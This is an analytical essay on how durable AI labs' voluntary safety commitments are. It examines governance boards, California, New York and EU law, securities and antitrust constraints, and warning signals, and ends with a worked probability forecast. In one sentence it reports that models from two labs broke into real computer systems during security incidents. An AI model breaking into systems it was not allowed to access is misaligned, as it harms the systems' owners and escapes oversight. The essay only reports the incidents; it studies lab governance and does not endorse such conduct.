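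When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected, and boycotts, lawsuits and a campaign by an activist investor followed. Seven US states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total.

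The following year Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and in territories under Israeli control, which the guardians had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its whole ice cream business, so the guardians could no longer impose costs on the rest of the group.

Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The guardians probably did not cause all of that fall, because Unilever's costs were also rising and investors reacted badly in January 2022 to its attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business. The reversal of the guardians' decision therefore supports Fried and Reiter's argument better than the fall in market value does.

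OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. The board had full legal authority to dismiss him, but it could not keep the company running without its staff.

Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because the possibility of removal should make the trustees cautious. They can push the company in a direction, he told Gioino, but "they can't go too far". He was describing a removal power held by investors, but the founders and employees now appear to hold it. Either way, trustees who fear removal will probably use their influence only for changes the company can tolerate. That would help protect inexpensive promises, such as regular Risk Reports, but would do much less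 to protect a pause that cost billions.

Three companies are too few to show that strong guardians usually fail. Fried and Reiter also measure failure partly by investor losses, which a supporter of the mission might accept. Still, both collapses began with a sudden public decision that staff or owners had not accepted. A forecaster should give more weight to guardians who have already won a smaller dispute than to those who have only a strong legal document.

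### Laws that hold a lab to its framework

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of a voluntary framework into a legal duty. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must follow the framework they publish and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

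That penalty is tiny compared with the cost of delay. Anthropic's third-quarter sales averaged about $1 million every eight minutes. The bad publicity from a state lawsuit would probably hurt a lab more than the fine. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because an attorney general cannot directly observe what happens inside a lab.

The law covers only catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. It doesn't cover OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research or Google's old ban on weapons work. A company's rule for testing dangerous models is enforceable until the company rewrites it and publishes its reasons. Google could lawfully loosen its retesting rule in April 2026 by changing the text, but it would have risked a penalty if it had ignored the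 old text.

Vague wording makes enforcement harder. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke the California law, and OpenAI defended the release with its own reading of the disputed sentence. The law also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which helps a company in such a dispute.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is now similar to California's law and carries penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal. The ban would have limited companies regardless of their own frameworks, whereas the final law lets them set most of their own limits. Congress could override both state laws.

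The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Companies that sign its code of practice promise to assess severe risks and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the AI Act requires every provider of a model with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and restrict a model's sale in Europe.

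Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of sales. That is slightly more than it would lose over three months if a one-month delay set back all its growth, so the threat of a fine could affect its decisions. But the company writes most of its own criteria for acceptable risk, and a lab that expects regulators to enforce its framework has a reason to promise less in the next version.

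### Investors who sue over safety claims

Shareholders can also sue a listed company that misleads them about safety. Investors who buy newly listed shares can recover losses caused by a materially false statement in the registration documents, usually without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. US law shields many forecasts by public companies from such suits, but not forecasts made in an IPO.

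Regulators can also act. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that, after two fatal crashes, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

The law punishes companies for deceiving investors, so it mainly deters them from secretly breaking a commitment they still claim to follow. A company that openly drops the commitment has told investors the truth, even if the change is reckless. Labs therefore have a reason to revise their rules openly rather than break them in secret, which makes their behavior easier to forecast but doesn't make the rules last. Shareholders who sue must also show a loss, which usually means the share price has already fallen, perhaps because of an accident.

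### Slowing down together

Several labs now say they would slow down only if their rivals did too. Antitrust law makes such promises harder to keep. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay their products are restricting what customers can buy. Good intentions are a weak defence, as the Supreme Court showed in 1978 when it rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

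On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that they accuse the companies' leaders of forming an illegal agreement through public statements in favour of slowing AI development. The subscribers will need evidence of an actual agreement, because companies may lawfully reach similar conclusions or copy one another. A joint timetable for pausing would be much easier to challenge in court. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

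Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both could be right, because a lab can pause alone or share many kinds of safety research without a waiver, but competing labs could not agree on when to stop training without antitrust risk. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

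Labs can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, since US antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government. A company that blames antitrust law for the lack of a coordinated pause should be able to point to the law or guidance it has requested. Until such a law or guidance exists, forecasters should assume that a promise to pause if others do has almost no effect.

### The barriers compared

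Antitrust law is missing from the table because it makes a joint pause harder and does not stop a company from abandoning one.

| Barrier | Who may act | What they know | Cost of acting | Who can remove it | What it protects best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees, by changing directors | Broad access, with exceptions | A public fight and possible removal | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Inexpensive promises |
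| Anthropic's Class F share | The founders, if most agree | Almost everything | Lower value of their own shares | It lapses when too few founders remain | Promises the founders still believe in |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Committee members, by halting a release | Access through the chair | Conflict with managers and staff | The foundation, within the 2025 terms | Safeguards at launch |
| OpenAI's 2025 terms | Two attorneys general | What OpenAI and whistleblowers tell them | Staff time and political attention | The attorneys general, by agreeing to changes | The foundation's control |
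| California and New York laws | State authorities | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers | A hard case over a small penalty | State legislatures or Congress | Rules on catastrophic risk, until the lab rewrites them |
| EU code and AI Act | The European Commission | Documents the lab must provide | A long case and possible trade disputes | EU lawmakers; a lab can leave the code but not the Act | Risk assessment and security |
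| Securities law | Shareholders and the markets regulator | Mostly what emerges after something goes wrong | High, though lawyers often work for a share of the award | Congress | Honesty about whether a promise is still in force |

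## Warning signs and how to turn them into a forecast

Labs face few legal barriers to rewriting their own safety commitments, so anyone who relies on one needs to notice when a change is coming. A useful warning sign appears before a lab weakens a commitment and appears less often when no weakening follows. Most familiar signs do poorly on one of these criteria. Even a good sign only changes the probability of a weakening, so a forecaster also needs to know how often labs weaken such commitments in an ordinary year.

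### How nine signals have performed

The table compares nine signals with the weakenings of safety commitments at six labs since April 2024. The first two rows cover only the pause pledge, and the others cover the lab's next weakening of any kind. The last column runs to early December 2026.

| Signal | Where to look | Weakening followed | Nothing has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor clause added | Old and new policy texts | Google after 7 months, Anthropic after 16 | OpenAI, 20 months |
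| Hard limit becomes a goal | "Will" replaced by "may" or "aim to" | Google after 7 months | Anthropic, 9 months |
| Threshold redefined | Change logs, read beside recent test results | Anthropic after 7 and 2 months | Anthropic, three changes since April 2026 |
| Safety report late or missing | Release dates against report dates | xAI and Google after 6 months, Google again after 2 | Z.ai, which had little left to weaken |
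| Senior safety staff leave | Their own public statements | OpenAI after 11 months and about 6, Anthropic after 15 days | No clear case |
| Safety team dissolved | Company announcements, staff accounts | OpenAI after 11 months and about 6 | No clear case |
| Leaders argue that acting alone is pointless | Essays, interviews | None clearly in advance | Anthropic since June 2026, OpenAI since September |
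| Lobbying against matching rules | Letters to lawmakers, leaked drafts | Google and OpenAI within about 8 months | Anthropic since October 2026 |
| A rival weakens its promise | The same record for other labs | 8 of 39 lab-quarters | 31 of 39 lab-quarters |

Late or missing reports seem to be the best warning sign. Google reused an older model's evaluations for its Deep Think upgrade in February 2026, then in April loosened its rule on retesting. This example is weak evidence, though, because Google weakened a commitment in three of its ten quarters, so any two consecutive quarters had about an even chance of including one.

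The first two signals overlap. Google added its competitor clause and made its hold on development optional in the same revision, so its entries in those two rows count as one observation. OpenAI is the main counterexample, since it slowed its own research in August 2026 without using its clause.

Changes to capability thresholds are a weak warning sign because Anthropic makes them often. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, six of the policy's eight revisions since 2023 altered at least one threshold. An assessor should look for a change that loosens a threshold just as a model approaches it.

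The threshold for automated AI research may be an example. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model has not crossed it if overall progress is steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if research would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, and AI restored the full pace, AI would account for half of all progress, but the model would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that such a balance might well continue, whereas it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible aim, but the change also gives the company more room before the threshold applies.

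Leaders usually wait until they are announcing a weaker safety commitment to argue that acting alone is pointless, so the argument comes too late to serve as a warning. Anthropic did this in February 2026. It made the argument again in June, saying that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, but no major weakening had followed by early December.

A lab's lobbying doesn't reliably predict whether it will weaken its safety commitments either. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed Senate Bill 1047, a stricter forerunner of California's current law, a few months after promising in Seoul to write their own safety frameworks. All three later weakened those frameworks. But Anthropic, which cautiously favoured the amended bill, added its competitor clause before any of them.

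How a company complies with a law may be more informative. Just before California's current law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the main policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. Less than two months later, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. A company that is sure it will keep a pledge has less reason to leave it out of a binding document, though lawyers might advise any company to put as little as possible into one.

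Anthropic's leaked federal bill is too recent to judge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

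### Testing one signal properly

A forecaster needs each signal's likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears before a weakening divided by how often it appears otherwise. A ratio of 1 means the signal carries no information. Only one of the nine signals occurs often enough to calculate its ratio from the labs' record. The table covers the 54 lab-quarters from July 2024 to September 2026.

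| | Another lab weakened a promise in the previous quarter | No other lab did |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | 8 | 4 |
| No weakening | 31 | 11 |

The signal, a weakening by another lab, appeared before 8 of 12 weakenings (67%) and in 31 of the 42 quarters without one (74%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.9, which makes the signal useless for forecasting. It is too common to be informative, since some lab is nearly always weakening something. Labs may still copy one another over a longer or shorter period.

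### What the resignations at Anthropic revealed

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy 15 days later. In his letter, Sharma described "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and said that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

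That looks like a warning, but the letter named no policy or decision. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called it "painfully devoid of specifics" and noted that Sharma hoped to study poetry. Sharma could have known about the coming change, since for a year staff had been able to read early discussion of a similar policy, but no public evidence shows that he left because of it.

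Jacob Coxon gave more specific reasons when he resigned on 8 September. He had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was not on the safety staff. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

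Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes his sincerity easier to believe. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was predicting that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

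So far Anthropic has mostly moved in the other direction. Later that month its chief executive called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November, less than two weeks after the listing, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

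These steps could be expensive. If the six-week delay set all of Anthropic's growth back by six weeks, monthly revenue would be about $0.9 billion lower until the company caught up. But this account comes from Anthropic itself, which calls the waiting period experimental. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive hoped to formalise the steps over time, so the company can easily drop them for now.

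A forecaster who had simply added up the signs in the autumn, including a resignation, a leaked bill and a stock market listing, would have expected Anthropic to loosen its rules. The publicity from Coxon's posts, which reached more than 100 million people, may have pushed the company towards caution instead. The summer's security incidents, in which models from both labs broke into real computer systems, may also have done so.

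Resignations are also hard to count fairly. Fortune (2026) found that people more senior than Coxon had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI mostly revealed a weakening that had already happened, since his team had reportedly been short of its promised computing power for months. Large safety teams also lose people every year for ordinary reasons. An assessor should decide in advance which resignations count, such as those of team leaders who publicly cite safety, and also record team leaders who leave quietly.

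When employees leave a lab without raising safety concerns, their silence is more informative if they were free to speak. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising such concerns. If several of its safety leaders left without complaint, that would be mild evidence that they had seen nothing alarming. It would be much weaker evidence at a lab that restricts what former staff can say.

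### Who tracks the edits

The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard is the most directly useful tracker because the group's staff compare companies' actions with their policies. The group also checked the Seoul promises within days of the February 2025 deadline and reported that companies had fallen short (The Midas Project, 2025). It favours stronger regulation, so assessors should also read the original texts.

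Open Terms Archive automates the first step. Since November 2025 it has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day, which makes it much harder for a company to edit one unnoticed. The archive focuses on how companies govern the use of their products. People still have to decide whether an edit matters.

Companies also keep records. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for several versions of its policy, but lists none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which did the most to weaken the pause pledge. Assessors had to compare those versions with earlier ones themselves.

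Anthropic also archives the safety goals it has completed or meaningfully modified. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. A non-binding goal can therefore lead to real work, though Anthropic itself decides when it has met one.

### Forecasting questions that became hard to settle

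The closest public forecasts are on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In one question, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, traders bet on whether the security promises in the company's first policy would make it stop scaling up its models for a month or more. They put the chance at 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October. Traders may have doubted a pause because they expected Anthropic to have its security ready in time, so the low odds are not necessarily a forecast that it would weaken its commitments.

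The six-week delay in November 2026 shows how hard the question has become to answer. The delay was longer than a month and partly about securing model weights. But Anthropic had rewritten the 2023 commitments by then, so it is debatable whether those commitments caused the delay. The person who wrote the question has to agree on the answer with Hubinger, who works for Anthropic.

Traders had a similar argument about *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, which had an end-of-2025 deadline. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. One trader thought this settled the question, but another replied that Anthropic had not called the model itself ASL-3. The question used an older definition of the term. Since October 2024, Anthropic had applied it only to safeguards, not models. *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* may be even harder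 to settle, because version 3.0 stopped specifying what that level requires.

A good forecasting question therefore quotes the promise as it is worded on the day of the forecast and avoids relying on terms the company can redefine. It should also name judges who do not work for the company.

### A worked forecast

Suppose someone wants to know whether Anthropic will weaken its Risk Report promises between 5 December 2026 and 4 December 2027. The July 2026 text is the baseline. The answer is yes if more than six months pass between two published reports, or if a report omits a model that the July text required it to cover. It is also yes if Anthropic drops or makes optional the schedule, the outside review or the approval by its board and trust. Edits that only clarify the wording do not count. Two outsiders judge the answer separately, and a third decides if they disagree.

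The forecast starts with the base rate. These promises combine reporting with conditions on going ahead, so a reasonable comparison is with promises about testing a model, reporting on it or meeting a stated condition before release. Six of the 15 weakenings in the labs' record fit:

- xAI's late framework and Z.ai's missing one
- Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro
- xAI's release of a model above its honesty limit
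- OpenAI's disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex
- Google's Deep Think upgrade and the looser retesting rule that followed

The six labs had 60 lab-quarters between them, or 15 lab-years, so the rate is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4 a year. This is only illustrative, because another assessor might group the promises differently. If weakenings arrive at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − exp(−r) = 1 − exp(−0.4) = 33%

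The forecaster then adjusts the base rate for a warning sign. In July Anthropic narrowed the group of employees who must receive the unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It said it did so because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The base rate does not reflect this edit, because the labs' record does not include it. If the forecaster judges such an edit twice as likely when a weakening follows as when none does, the likelihood ratio is 2.

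A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, which are the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. A 33% chance is odds of 0.49. A likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.98, which is a probability of 0.98 ÷ 1.98, or about 50%.

The next adjustment should count only barriers that differ from the conditions behind the base rate. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trustees the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report. Williams and Freund note that companies are expected to provide broadly similar information under California law and the EU code, so Anthropic would save little by abandoning its reports. These facts might justify multiplying the odds by 0.7. The California penalty should not lower the odds further, because Anthropic complies with that law through its separate framework.

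The last adjustment is to multiply by 0.8, because producing a report mostly takes staff time, whereas several of the six comparison cases involved rules that could have delayed a product. Close competition needs no adjustment because rivals were close for almost all of the period used to calculate the base rate.

| Step | Multiply odds by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 0.49 | 33% |
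| July edit | 2 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Barriers | 0.7 | 0.69 | 41% |
| Low cost of keeping the promise | 0.8 | 0.55 | 36% |

The final figure is close to the base rate because the adjustments nearly cancel out. All three multipliers are judgements, so it is worth checking how much each input affects the result.

| Change to the inputs | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Ignore the July edit | 22% |
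| Count the July edit twice, as two signals | 52% |
| Treat the November delay as evidence of restraint (multiply by 0.7) | 28% |
| Count only late or missing documents (0.2 a year), with no discount for low cost | 24% |
| Base rate of 0.15 a year | 15% |
| Base rate of 0.87 a year | 61% |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make because the July revision also changed the threshold for automated research. A forecaster working through a list of signals could count that one decision as two signals. The fifth row removes the discount for undemanding promises because its base rate already comes from such promises.

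The last two rows matter most. Six events in 15 lab-years give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.87 events per lab-year. The real uncertainty is wider because labs probably influence one another, so this forecast can't be much more precise than "probably not, but quite possibly."

The forecast should also change as time passes. A 36% chance over a year is equivalent to about 20% over six months, so if nothing has happened by June 2027 and no new signal has appeared, the forecaster should lower it to about 20%. Anthropic published a report in August 2026 and the next is due within six months, so February 2027 will be an early test.

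### Scoring it later

The Brier score is a simple way to grade a forecast. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| 36%, with adjustments | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 33%, base rate only | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 50%, a coin toss | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One result is almost no evidence about whether the method works, since events that a good forecaster gives a 36% chance should still happen about one time in three. Testing it takes dozens of questions about different labs and promises. If the adjusted forecasts do not score better over time than the base rate alone, the signals are adding noise and the forecaster should drop them.

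Questions with short deadlines speed this up. For example, Anthropic aims to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Forecasters will know within six weeks whether it meets that date.

### Hindsight and gaming

After a safety commitment weakens, it is easy to find an earlier event that looks like a warning sign. Mrinank Sharma's letter seems significant because Anthropic made a major policy change within weeks, but few people would now cite it as evidence if the company had changed nothing that month. Forecasters can reduce this hindsight bias by choosing their signals from events up to 2025, writing them down, and testing them only on events from 2026 onward.

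Predictions also need to say which promises will fail and when, or nobody can score them. In July 2024 Hermle and Leicht wrote that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Anthropic dropped its pause pledge 19 months later, so they deserve credit for the warning. But they didn't specify which promises would fail, and they gave no probability or date. Anthropic has kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though those are inconvenient too.

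Companies can also learn which signs attract attention and avoid them. A lab can move a safety team to another division instead of dissolving it, as Google is doing with its responsibility team. It can describe a looser rule as a clarification, lobby through a trade association, or write a framework so thin that it never needs weakening. Anthropic's draft bill became a signal only because someone leaked it.

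Signals that companies can easily fake will become less useful as more people watch them. Release dates, which models a report covers, and how much time outside testers get are harder to fake, because customers and testers see them too.
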